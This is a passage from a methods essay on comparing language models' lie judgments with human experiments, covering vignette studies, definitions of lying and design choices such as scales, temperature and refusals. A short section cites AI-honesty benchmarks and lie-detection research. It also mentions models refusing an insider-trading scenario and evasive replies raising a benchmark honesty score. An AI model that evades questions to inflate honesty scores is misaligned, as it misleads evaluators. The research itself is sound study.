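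Some participants in the later experiments explained their answers by saying that the speaker had told the truth after all. Turri and Turri take this as evidence that the wording of the answers can't fully explain the results. But they didn't formally code the explanations, which therefore show that some people consider falsity important, but not how many.

### Honest mistakes and the choice of human raters

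American adults largely agree on how to judge an honest mistake, whether they answer a yes-or-no question or choose among four descriptions. But Weissman and Terkourafi cite an experiment by Danziger in which Mopan Maya participants treated an accidental false claim as a lie, while American participants did not.

Judgments of lying also vary with age. Cantarero, Król and colleagues (2025), in *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, showed 194 children comics in which characters made true or false statements with honest or deceptive intent. They found that children aged five and six were more likely than those aged nine and ten to judge false statements to be lies.

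If a model rated Priya's statement as a lie when she was honestly wrong about her brakes, its rating would therefore differ from that of most American adults but match that of some people. A published comparison should specify which people's ratings the model is supposed to match.

### Giving people and models the same answers

The table shows how often readers said that the speaker lied in an accidental truth.

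| Answers available | Story | Said the speaker lied | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Jacob, long version | 78% | Turri and Turri (2015) |
| Tried to tell the truth or a lie, and succeeded or failed | Jacob, short version | 5% | Turri and Turri (2015) |
| Tried to lie and did, or only thinks he lied | Jacob, short version | 10% | Turri and Turri (2015) |
| The same two answers, with the truth of the statement added | Jacob, short version | 81% | Wiegmann and colleagues (2016) |
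| Lied or didn't lie | Karen | 67% | Turri and Turri (2021) |
| Thinks she lied and did, or thinks she lied but did not | Karen | 26% | Turri and Turri (2021) |

Suppose a model classifies the speaker's statement as a lie in 75% of its answers to such stories. That rate is close to the human rate in the first row and very far from the human rates in the second and third. None of these comparisons means much unless the model and the people had the same answer options. The surrounding questions have to match too. If the model first has to state whether Jacob's remark was true, it should be compared with readers who also had to do that first.

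"Priya lied" and "Priya didn't lie" are better main answers for new ratings of Priya's story, because the contrast options are hard to interpret. The contrast options are still useful as a second test, with different readers and separate runs of the model. In Karen's story, they greatly reduced the number of people who called the accidental truth a lie but didn't change answers about the ordinary lie. A model that changed its answers in the same way would resemble people more closely than one that matched a single percentage. If the model also changed its answers about the ordinary lie, the new wording would be affecting it differently from people.

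## Adding statements that are true but misleading

In every version of the bicycle story so far, Priya says what she wants Leo to believe. She could also mislead him with a true statement. Suppose Leo asks to borrow the bicycle and she answers, "I've got errands all over town on Saturday." She does have errands, but she plans to do them by bus, and she hopes Leo will conclude that she needs the bicycle. She knows her statement is true, so a rater who considers only her words will find neither falsity nor believed falsity.

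### Four steps to a verdict

Judging Priya's answer takes four steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them.

| Step | In Priya's case | How a model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the literal statement | She has errands in town on Saturday. | It reads the sentence as a claim about the bicycle, and so as false. |
| Infer what the statement conveys | She needs the bicycle on Saturday. | It takes the remark as a bit of news about her weekend. |
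| See that the speaker believes this is false | She plans to take the bus. | It assumes she is sincere, or checks only the facts. |
| Decide whether conveying it counts as lying | People disagree. | It applies a stricter or looser standard than people do. |

A model will probably answer that Priya didn't lie if it misses what she is conveying, or if it follows the whole story but counts only false statements as lies. A high rating is also ambiguous, because the model may have thought her statement was false. To find out what produced a rating, researchers can ask the model whether Priya's statement was true, what she wanted Leo to think, and whether she believed that herself.

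These questions are also useful for human readers. *On commitment to untruthful implicatures* (Meibauer, 2023) describes an experiment by Mazzarella and colleagues that excluded 130 of 291 potential participants because they couldn't correctly answer a question about what a speaker had implied. If a human sample includes many such readers, some of its low lie ratings come from people who didn't notice the deception.

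Adding an honest version of the story also helps. In this version, when Priya answers Leo, she expects to need the bicycle, and she is offered a lift only later. What she conveyed turns out to be false, but she believed it at the time. If a model rated this version as highly as the deceptive one, its ratings would not reflect her belief.

### Can misleading someone be lying?

Philosophers who restrict lying to what the speaker says would not count Priya as lying in either version. *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out two influential definitions of this kind. For Jennifer Saul, people lie if they say something they believe is false and take themselves to be in a warranting context, roughly a situation where saying something means vouching for it. Andreas Stokke's definition requires that the speaker says something she believes is false and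 proposes to make it common ground, meaning something everyone in the conversation accepts. Neither definition includes an intent to deceive.

Stokke's main argument is that misleading speakers, unlike liars, aren't committed to the false claim they convey, so they can later deny having made it. In his example, Dennis is going to Paul's party and hopes Rebecca will stay away. When she asks if he is going, he answers, "I have to work." This is true, because he has a long day of work before the party. If Rebecca later accuses him of lying, he can reply that he never claimed he wasn't going, which he couldn't do if he had answered no.

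In their study of misleading statements, Wiegmann and colleagues reply that Dennis's defence is weak because Rebecca asked a yes-or-no question, and "I have to work" answers it only if it means no. They contrast this with a case of Saul's, in which a dying woman asks a doctor about her son. The doctor knows the son has just died, but says he saw him yesterday and he was fine. A doctor who had heard nothing since could sensibly give the same answer, so this doctor can deny implying that the son is alive more easily than Dennis can deny implying no. This suggests that speakers are more committed to some implicatures than to others.

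Meibauer defines lying more broadly, counting an untruthful implicature as a lie if it is based on an assertion. He argues that an implicature can be true or false and is part of the total meaning that an utterance conveys. A speaker can later withdraw an implicature, but that doesn't show that she never intended it.

The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn takes a position between these two. On his account, a speaker lies if she intends to communicate something she believes is false and commits herself to it, whether or not she says it outright. She is committed if she can't consistently dismiss a demand to show that she knows it. So some implicatures can be lies, but not all of them are. The test can be hard to apply, though. If someone asked Dennis how he knew he wouldn't be at the party, it isn't obvious whether he could consistently dismiss the question by saying he had only mentioned work.

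Experiments on blame and trust give each side some support. Mazzarella's participants compared a speaker who said something false with one who implied it. Of 41 people, 26 chose to punish the speaker who said it, a majority that could be due to chance. But 30 of 41 trusted the speaker who only implied it more, so implying something false damages a reputation less. Bonalumi and colleagues studied promises. In one of their stories, Jack tells Ben that he needs his 200 euros back in time to pay Monday's rent. Ben replies that he will definitely pay Jack back, either with or without adding "before Monday", and then pays on Thursday. The researchers argue that Ben's commitment depends on what he meant, not on whether he mentioned Monday.

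A gap in trust could exist even if commitment comes in degrees, so it doesn't show the sharp boundary between lying and misleading that Saul and Stokke need. For a comparison with a model, the boundary that ordinary readers draw matters more.

### How people rate misleading statements

The early experiments were mostly small, and their results conflict. Weissman and Terkourafi gave 20 people fifteen false implicatures and found that eleven had mean lie ratings below the middle of a seven-point scale, meaning that readers on average did not consider them lies. Antomo and colleagues had 30 people use a five-point scale on which 1 meant a clear lie. The median was 1 for ordinary lies and 2 for deceptive implicatures. *How the truth can make a great lie* (Wiegmann and Willemsen, 2017) tested eight cases with about 100 readers each, and most readers agreed that the speaker had lied.

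Wiegmann and colleagues designed their later study to explain such differences. The analysis includes 371 of the 402 people who started it. Each person read fourteen stories, all in the same form, with either an outright lie, a plain truth or a misleading statement. In one story, Robert wants to harm Ben, the mayor, and tells his friends, "In the hotel bar I saw Ben kissing a woman!" Robert knows that the woman was Ben's wife. In the outright lie he adds that she was not Ben's wife, and in the plain truth he adds that she was. Readers then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that Robert had lied.

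The 185 people who read the misleading versions gave ten of the fourteen statements mean ratings clearly above the midpoint of 4. Three were close to the midpoint, and one was clearly below it. Every misleading statement scored lower than the matching outright lie and higher than the matching truth. The table shows three of the stories.

| Speaker | What he says | What it wrongly suggests | Mean lie rating |
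|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel manager, asked for a car to take a sick woman to hospital | He owns one car and will need it later. | He has no other car. He has four. | 6.51 |
| Robert | He saw Ben kissing a woman. | She was not Ben's wife. | 5.05 |
| Tom, asked about a man his friend Pam still loves | He believes the man has a girlfriend. | Tom doesn't know for sure. | 3.14 |

A single label such as "misleading statement" therefore covers cases that people treat very differently. A model tested only on statements like the hotel manager's could call every statement a lie and still seem to agree with people.

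The remarks most like Priya's got middling ratings. In four of the stories, the implicature depends on the particular conversation and on the assumption that the speaker's reply is relevant, and the mean ratings for these ranged from 3.77 to 4.55. This is a problem for the argument about Dennis, because an answer that is irrelevant unless it implies something should strongly commit the speaker to what it implies. These cases are probably the most useful for comparing models with people, since a model can't match people's ratings by choosing one end of the scale.

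No individual reader gave all fourteen statements the same rating, and 42% used both 1 and 7 at least once. Most people therefore probably don't apply a single rule to every implicature. The ratings don't prove this, because a strict reader who made an exception for the hotel manager would also use both ends of the scale.

### What goes with a high lie rating

Readers of the misleading versions answered five other questions about each story. Half answered them before giving their lie ratings and half afterwards, but the order did not significantly affect those ratings. To keep one answer from influencing another, the researchers compared one half's mean lie ratings with the other half's answers to the five questions.

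Lie ratings correlated most strongly with how far readers thought the speaker had committed himself to the false claim (0.87). They also correlated with how strongly he had suggested the claim (0.79) and how likely his hearers were to believe it (0.68). Lie ratings tended to be higher when his behaviour was morally worse (the correlation with moral goodness was −0.58). Their correlation with whether the statement was factually false was only 0.46, which could be chance with so few stories.

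Tom's story has by far the lowest score for both commitment and lying, so it could account for much of the first correlation. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published means are about 0.79 for commitment and 0.64 for suggestion. Commitment still has the higher correlation, but thirteen stories is a small sample. The result also doesn't show that people first judge commitment and then decide whether someone lied, because they may find the two questions similar.

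Among readers of the same story, ratings of lying correlated almost as strongly with ratings of falsity (0.47 on average) as with ratings of commitment (0.50). Readers who call a misleading statement a lie therefore often also think it is false. In the hotel manager's case, the mean rating for factual falsity was 5.84 out of 7, presumably because readers took "one car" to mean exactly one. But in another story, readers rated the statement only 1.70 for falsity and 5.62 for lying, so people evidently think someone can lie without saying anything false.

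Other experiments suggest that moral disapproval has limited influence on lie ratings, though it could still raise them. Shurakov (2025), in *Experimental Contribution to Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, reports a study with Wiegmann on whether people's use of "lie" depends on how much is at stake, or on whether lying is forbidden or obligatory. One experiment found an effect, but a better-controlled version did not. Researchers writing new stories probably don't need to match the stakes exactly.

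Two design choices matter for reusing the ratings from the fourteen stories. The researchers excluded people who said that an honestly mistaken speaker had lied, which removes some of those who judge whether someone lied by whether the statement was false. They also stated each speaker's motive, which Weissman and Terkourafi did not. Stating the motive may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, because a reader who doesn't know that Priya wants to keep her bicycle might take her answer as an innocent remark. Nobody has shown how much of the difference this explains, since the two studies also used different statements.

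Readers also had no way to say that Robert had misled his friends without lying, so some may have agreed that he lied because they had no better way to object. Studies that offered both descriptions suggest that the missing option explains only a little of this agreement. Reins and Wiegmann found that participants still judged most deceptive implicatures to be lies, and Viebahn and colleagues found that the extra option slightly reduced the lie ratings.

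### Presuppositions, gestures and other languages

People can also deceive others without speaking, or with a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. Reins and colleagues compared these methods using the same plots. In one, Emma buys a house with money she inherited from her mother and then wins the lottery. An acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, and Emma doesn't want to mention the inheritance.

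The table distinguishes two kinds of implicature. A generalized implicature normally comes with certain words. For example, "I won the lottery and bought this place" suggests that the win paid for the house. A particularized implicature, such as Priya's, depends on the particular conversation. The last column gives the ratings for all the plots together.

| Method | What Emma does | Usual rating of the method |
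|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Admits" that she bought the house with her winnings | A lie |
| Generalized implicature | Says that she won the lottery last year and bought this place | A lie |
| Particularized implicature | Says that winning the lottery lets people buy their dream houses | Lower, and different from plot to plot |
| Action | Shows a photo of herself at the house with a giant lottery cheque | A lie |

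The analysis covered 136 Russians in Moscow (most of them students), 97 Russians living in Western countries and 300 people in the United Kingdom. All participants gave a moral judgment of the act before saying whether the person had lied or misled someone, so they didn't need the word "lie" to express disapproval. The pattern of ratings was similar across the three groups. The Moscow group gave slightly lower ratings overall, but the difference was statistically reliable only for actions.

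The Moscow readers also considered the acts less misleading than the British readers did, so they may have seen less deception in the stories rather than having a narrower concept of lying. Collecting ratings for both "misled" and "lied" can help separate these explanations for a model too. Low ratings for both would probably mean that the model failed to detect the deception, while a low rating for lying and a high one for misleading would suggest that it detected the deception but doesn't classify it as a lie.

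*Against PCI-GCI uniformity* (2021) found less willingness to call indirect deception lying. According to Reins and colleagues, German and Chinese participants mostly judged generalized implicatures to be lies, but not particularized implicatures or actions. Control experiments indicated that moral judgments didn't explain the difference. However, the stories for each method of deception differed in other ways too, so the matched plots are better evidence about actions. There were only four of these plots, and the researchers dropped two of the sixteen versions because readers could take the statements as literally false.

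*Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn et al., 2021) extended the research to questions. Suppose Priya asks Leo, "Have you heard that my bicycle was stolen?" when it is in her hall. She doesn't assert that it was stolen, but her question presupposes it, and she wants Leo to believe it. People judged such questions to be lies even when they had the option of calling them misleading or deceptive instead. A model that rated only false assertions as lies would differ from people on these questions.

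Ratings of the same remark can also vary between countries. In Coleman and Kay's stories, Mary's evasive answer about her ex-boyfriend had a mean rating of 3.48 in the United States, 3.19 in Saudi Arabia, 4.12 in Spain and 4.84 in Ecuador. But one translated story is weak evidence of a cultural difference, for the same reasons that the other replications of the eight stories are hard to interpret.

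The largest cross-cultural study, *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?*, had 3,660 participants in Chile, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They read deceptive implicatures and judged whether the speaker had lied and whether the statement was true or false. Participants judged some literally true statements to be lies, and some to be false. The patterns were very similar across the ten countries, so it is reasonable to expect a model's ratings of misleading statements to follow much the same pattern in different languages.

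### How well models understand what a speaker implies

Early language models had trouble with the steps that come before judging whether a speaker is lying. In February 2023, for example, tests showed that ChatGPT had difficulty separating what a speaker said from what the speaker implied.

In one of these tests, Sam says that Gus ate most of a cake, when Gus ate all of it. "Most" is literally true but suggests that some cake was left. In an earlier experiment, people judged such statements false 50% of the time, and 44% of the time when instructed to judge them literally. ChatGPT judged them false 81% of the time under the ordinary instructions and 78% under the literal ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's answers also did not vary with context as people's do. People are more likely to take "a crab or a starfish" to mean "not both" when someone has asked what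 Julie found than when someone has asked who found a crab or a starfish.

Later models did much better at working out what speakers mean. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) used multiple-choice questions about dialogue from a Chinese sitcom. GPT-4 answered 94.0% correctly, about the same as people, who scored 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.0%.

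A 2025 study, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The linguistic pragmatics of LLMs*, tested GPT-4 and 147 people on dialogues. GPT-4 scored 4.80, and the best human score was 4.55. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 understood the dialogues better. Springer Nature Communities' *When AI Reads Between the Lines* appears to describe the same study. In it, the researcher says that people might have done better with more context, but that the reviewers insisted on not explaining what the test measured.

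Given these results, a recent model is unlikely to misrate Priya just because it can't work out what she is implying. Whether it would keep track of her belief is less certain, because the evidence on false beliefs is mixed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* (2025) describes difficulty with sentences beginning "I believe that". A vignette is probably easier, because the narrator states what Priya plans to do and she isn't the one asking the model a question. But a model that treated factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty, as models did when detecting lies in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, would still judge her honest, because what she says contains no factual error.

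### GPT-4's lie judgments in six languages

At least one study, which the searches of October 2026 missed, directly compares lie judgments by people and a language model. Shurakov, Kolbe, Engelmann and Wiegmann describe it in a book chapter that is also part of Shurakov's doctoral thesis. They gave GPT-4 deceptive implicatures in six languages and compared its answers with existing judgments from people in several countries. The human data probably come from the ten-country study, because the main languages of its samples would also be six: Chinese, English, German, Hebrew, Japanese and Spanish.

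GPT-4's judgments correlated strongly with people's, but it called the statements lies more often than people did and called them false less often. A model that relied on factual accuracy, or one that repeated the standard philosophical view that misleading is not lying, would have called few of these statements lies. The second possibility matters when testing for memorized verdicts. GPT-4's lower rate of falsity judgments also contrasts with the results for ChatGPT in 2023, which called too many literally true statements false.

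One explanation is that GPT-4 separates judgments of truth from judgments of lying more sharply than people do. It might judge truth by a statement's literal meaning and lying by what the speaker was trying to convey. People seem to mix the two judgments more, as when they called the hotel manager's statement false.

The correct-answer effect could produce the same result. Suppose that 65% of people say that a speaker lied and 30% say that the statement was false. A model that always gave the majority answer would always say that the speaker lied and never say that the statement was false. It would attribute lying more often than people do, and falsity less often, even if it had the same concepts of both.

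Statements that most people don't consider lies, such as Tom's, could distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-4 has a broader concept of lying, it should call these statements lies more often than people do, whereas if it only exaggerates the majority view, it should call them lies less often. The test would also be worth running on current models, since GPT-4 was released in 2023 and newer models may classify such statements differently.

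## Putting the stories to a model and collecting ratings

A person in a lying study normally answers the questionnaire once, but a researcher can give it to a model thousands of times, with or without earlier stories in the conversation, and can change how random the answers are. These choices affect the ratings, and some have no equivalent in a study with people.

### A worked case from 2023

The deception study by Almeida and colleagues illustrates the procedure. It tested models from 2023, so its results are out of date, but later studies still use the same methods.

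The study used three scenarios, each with three versions in which deceiving someone seemed forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In each run, a model judged one randomly chosen version of each scenario. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation during a run, because the human participants had also judged several stories. The researchers cleared the conversation between runs. They did 100 runs per model, which gives about 33 answers for each of the nine versions.

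They controlled the format with a system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. It described the model as an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales. It also gave sample questions, asked for only a number and told the model not to explain its reasoning.

To compare the answers, the researchers scored "forbidden" as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2. The standard deviation in the table measures how much answers to the same version vary.

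| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | Not reported | 100% | 67% |
| Correlation with human means | – | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Average standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 are missing because they wrote long replies instead of choosing an option, Claude in 73% of its answers and Llama in all of them. The models judged whether deceiving someone was allowed, not whether anyone had lied, so the figures illustrate a method but aren't direct evidence about lie ratings.

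### Wording and the order of answers

The main question and its answer options should match those given to the human readers word for word, because models can react to differences people would hardly notice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each item from an international survey of values. The models' answers sometimes changed with whether "God" was capitalised or how "organisation" was spelled, and models chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important".

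After the main run, the stories are worth repeating with a few paraphrases of the question, such as "Was Priya lying?" and "Did Priya tell Leo a lie?" If rewording the question changes the ratings as much as switching from people to the model does, the difference between people and the model has no clear meaning. The paraphrases should keep the word "lie", since "Was Priya dishonest?" is a different question.

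The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. Almeida and colleagues cite research in which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, described itself as conservative when the political options were in one order and as liberal when the order was reversed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used both orders for every questionnaire. For lie ratings, half the runs could list "Priya lied" first and the other half "Priya didn't lie". The results for the two halves should appear separately, because an average would hide any difference.

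Options can also give away the answer. In *TactfulToM*, models were much worse at explaining in their own words why someone told a white lie than at picking the reason from a list. Questions that check whether a model understood the story, such as what Priya wanted Leo to think, are therefore more informative without options.

### Whether to define lying

The human studies did not define lying for their participants. Researchers who study honesty in AI systems usually define it, but they disagree on the definition.

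*The MASK Benchmark* counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends others to believe it. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) dropped the second condition and counted a statement as a lie if the model that made it believes it is false. By this definition, a model that is asked to name the capital of France incorrectly and answers "Toronto" has lied, although it probably didn't intend to deceive anyone. They chose this definition because it covers the falsehoods that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

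In its main text, *Did you lie?* describes a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes is false, and notes that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. This description excludes Jacob's statement because it was accidentally true, but the paper's judge prompt counts it as a lie.

The table applies the definitions to people in vignettes, which is not what their authors designed them for.

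| Case | MASK | Wang and colleagues | *Did you lie?*, main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob accidentally tells the truth | Lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| Schmallowitz's polite compliment | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| Priya's true remark about errands | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Jacob's honest mistake | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

None of the definitions counts a true but misleading statement as a lie, although people often do. Giving a model any of these definitions could therefore make its ratings differ from people's.

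The wording of a prompt can also depart from the definition behind it. In their prompt for classifying lies, Wang and colleagues ask only whether the assistant said anything factually inaccurate. This is reasonable in their experiments, because they have separate evidence that the model knows the truth. If the same question were used with vignettes, every honest mistake would count as a lie.

The main run should therefore leave "lie" undefined, but a second run with a definition is a useful check. If the prompt says that only the speaker's belief matters, and the model still answers that Priya didn't lie when her statement was accidentally true, it has misread the story or failed to apply the rule. A different concept of lying can't fully explain that answer. Such failures are plausible, since the Mistral model in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* rarely mentioned deceptive intent when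 it explained its verdicts.

### The rating scale

A yes-or-no question produces percentages that are easy to compare with those from the studies of Jacob and Karen. But if a model gives the same answer every time it is asked about a story, the percentage for that story can only be 0 or 100, which can't show whether the model treats one lie as clearer than another. A seven-point scale can show this, although the ratings depend partly on how the researcher designs the scale.

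In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) measured this effect in five current models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models rated the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of texts on sixteen scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without decimals and with or without negative numbers. The researchers rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and compared scales that differed in only one respect.

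A single change moved scores by about 0.10 on average. It also moved roughly 20% of texts into a different category when the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high. Adding a detailed rubric didn't help.

A change of 0.10 would equal 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, which they didn't test. For comparison, the human means for the four misleading statements most like Priya's are all within 0.8 points of each other. Some of the change in scores comes from rounding, which is large on a three-point scale without decimals, and scores can also vary between runs on the same scale. Having the model rate the stories twice on the same scale would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

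Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. Toxicity was the only quality that runs from absent to strong instead of between two opposites. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint. "How much of a lie was it?" has the same structure, so its scale should start at 0 or 1. A scale of agreement with "Jacob lied" has two opposite ends, but if the human readers used 1 to 7, the model should too. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the main analysis on a second scale. For example, a lying study could check whether the stories keep their order on a scale from 0 to 10.

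Ratings that cluster at the end of the scale are another sign of trouble. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models rate a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum rating on all three questions about whether the physician acted from duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of duty didn't vary at all in two of the four conditions. If a model gave every deceptive statement a 7, its ratings couldn't show any difference between an outright lie and the hotel manager's misleading remark, and no later adjustment could recover one.

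### One story or several per conversation

When a model rates several stories in one conversation, the earlier stories and answers become part of its input. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral decisions in healthcare, used this method to imitate human participants. Each session represented one person, and the researchers cleared the history between sessions. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) instead gave the models each vignette in a new conversation, although each human participant answered three.

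Starting a new conversation for each story prevents earlier stories from influencing the rating. Rating several stories in one conversation is closer to how people fill in a long questionnaire, but it allows one answer to affect the next. For example, text-davinci-003 gave less right-leaning answers to a questionnaire about moral values after describing itself as liberal than after describing itself as conservative.

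The best number of stories per conversation is usually the number each person rated in the human study. Each of Turri and Turri's readers saw one story about Jacob, so a model should get one per conversation. Wiegmann and colleagues' readers rated fourteen stories, so those can share a conversation. The four versions of Priya's story should stay in separate conversations unless the human raters also saw them together, because comparing them reveals what the researcher changed.

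When the stories share a conversation, their order should vary from run to run. The researcher can use random orders, or a set of eight that puts each of Coleman and Kay's stories in every position once, and then compare a story's ratings when it comes first with those when it comes later. For example, Katerina's accidental truth might get a much higher rating straight after Moe's ordinary lie. If the order were fixed, that effect would look like part of the model's concept of lying.

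### What repeated runs measure

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a model gives each answer under one set of conditions. If 75% of the answers are that Priya lied, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 20 runs, 15 with 33 and 8 or 9 with 100. Even when all 20 runs agree, the model could still give a different answer up to about 14% of the time, compared with 3% after 100 unanimous runs.

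A hundred runs per story are enough for most purposes. A thousand would reduce the margin of error to less than 3 points but would still measure only one model's verdict on one story, so further effort is better spent on new stories.

Almeida and colleagues likened the spread of a model's answers to the spread of answers in a human population. Their results show a problem with this analogy, because the models' answers sometimes didn't vary at all. In another of their studies, a company chairman starts a programme knowing that it will harm the environment or, in a second version, help it. In both versions he says he doesn't care about that effect. 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he helped it intentionally. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, the figures were 100% and 0%.

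Park and colleagues first described the correct-answer effect in text-davinci-003, whose answers barely varied on some questions that divide people. The effect doesn't always occur. When Gemini Pro rated how much praise the chairman deserved for helping the environment, its answers varied more than people's did.

The effect also appears in a newer model. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) compares how 108 people and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rated someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". The model rated each sentence 20 times in each of four scale layouts. It gave every "only" sentence the maximum rating of 5 every time, while people's ratings averaged 4.31.

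Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs is noise around a single judgment. Two people, by contrast, can disagree about Jacob because they use the word "lie" differently, and each might give the same answer again tomorrow. Runs of one model all come from the same trained system, so they can't represent that kind of disagreement. Treating a thousand runs as a thousand participants will make even trivial differences between the model and people statistically significant, and such a result wouldn't extend to other models or stories.

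Telling a model to answer as different people doesn't guarantee much variety in its ratings. Wu and Dreher gave each model 200 invented respondents per condition, with ages, genders and student status based on the human samples. An age difference of almost 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale, and usually by less than 0.10. The human data didn't include each participant's age, so it isn't known how much the ratings should have changed.

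### Temperature

The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how often a model gives less probable answers. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). The table shows the result for a one-word verdict with two options.

| Says "lied" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 60% |
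| 99% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 99.99% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Temperature can therefore change how divided a model's ratings look when the model is split between several answers, but it has little effect when the model is nearly certain to give one. This may explain why the evidence looks inconsistent. Brousse and Radpour found that Llama's ratings remained highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. But in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeated nine experiments from operations management, higher temperatures spread out the answers and brought their distribution closer to people's. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the choice of temperature shifted the rate at which one model broke the rules in an insider-trading scenario by up to 48 percentage points.

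Almeida and colleagues chose high temperatures to get more varied answers. Based on a few trials, they set GPT-4 to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 and Gemini Pro to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warned that the numbers aren't interchangeable between models. If a researcher raises the temperature until a model's answers vary as much as people's, the similar variation is no longer evidence that the model and people are alike, because the researcher has fitted the model to the human data.

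The provider's default temperature is a sensible main setting because the researcher hasn't chosen it to produce a particular result. A second run at a lower or higher temperature will show whether the conclusions depend on this setting. If a model's answer probabilities are available, the researcher can read them directly for a one-word verdict instead of repeating the run. Almeida and colleagues couldn't do this with any of their models.

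### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning could help a model keep Priya's belief separate from the facts. It could also lead the model to recall a definition of lying and apply it strictly, which would push borderline ratings towards the ends of the scale.

We can't tell from human data which setting makes the fairer comparison. In two of Turri and Turri's experiments, readers who had to answer quickly and readers who had to think first called accidentally true statements lies about equally often. The two experiments differed in other ways, but their results don't suggest that more thought changes people's verdicts much.

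It is therefore best to run the stories both with and without reasoning where the model allows it, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* did with seven of its twelve models. If only the ratings of accidental truths change, reasoning is probably affecting how the model handles belief and fact. If the ratings of ordinary lies and plain truths change too, the model may have been misreading the stories when it ran without reasoning. The choice of scale still matters when models reason more, since Jo and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced their models' sensitivity to the scale only slightly.

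A current model given Almeida and colleagues' instruction not to explain its answer may still reason before its visible reply, so the researcher should report the reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

### Refusals and unusable answers

Suppose that in 100 runs of Priya's story, the model says 45 times that she lied, says 15 times that she didn't, and refuses to answer 40 times. The answer that she lied makes up 75% of the valid answers but 45% of all runs. Publishing only the 75% would hide the fact that, if the model had answered every time, the share could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%.

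Counting a refusal as a "no" can distort the results. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused the insider-trading scenario at every temperature, so their recorded rate of violations was practically zero. That rate doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had taken part. *The MASK Benchmark* reports evasive replies as a separate category, but its honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evades more questions can get a higher score.

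Most lying vignettes are mild, so formatting will probably cause more unusable answers than refusals will. A strict formatting rule can discard clear ratings. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* includes a prompt with the warning that any extra word or punctuation will make the answer invalid. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, instead recovered ratings that were valid but in the wrong format. It makes sense to keep a reply that contains one clear rating, provided that the rule for extracting the rating is fixed in advance and applied to every model.

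Cummins counts the remaining failures as part of a model's performance. The report should list them for each story, because a model that rates every ordinary lie but refuses to rate half the misleading statements is missing ratings for the cases that matter. The report should also include any retries, since asking again until the model gives a rating would hide this pattern.

### Fixing the settings in advance

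A researcher who tries enough combinations of settings can find one that matches the human data well. Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires with 252 combinations of settings. He varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the items came together or separately. Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 in the human data, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

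GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 gave the closest match, a correlation of 0.24. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation was −0.18. Any sample of 85 would produce some of this spread. When Cummins repeatedly split the human data in half, the correlation in one half typically differed from the correlation in the other by 0.24, while the simulated correlations typically differed from it by 0.26. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one combination of settings came closer to the correlation in one half than the other half did.

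A good match is therefore weak evidence if the researcher chose the settings after seeing the human ratings. The researcher should fix the main settings, and list the alternatives with them, after a trial on stories outside the comparison and before the first full run. The report should include the results from the alternative settings even when they differ from the main ones. It should also give the exact version of the model, such as gpt-4-0314, which Almeida and colleagues used, because two versions sold under the same name may rate the same story differently.

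## Measuring how closely the ratings agree

Each story has an average rating from people and one from the model. Researchers can compare these averages in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. The ratings below are invented and run from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie).

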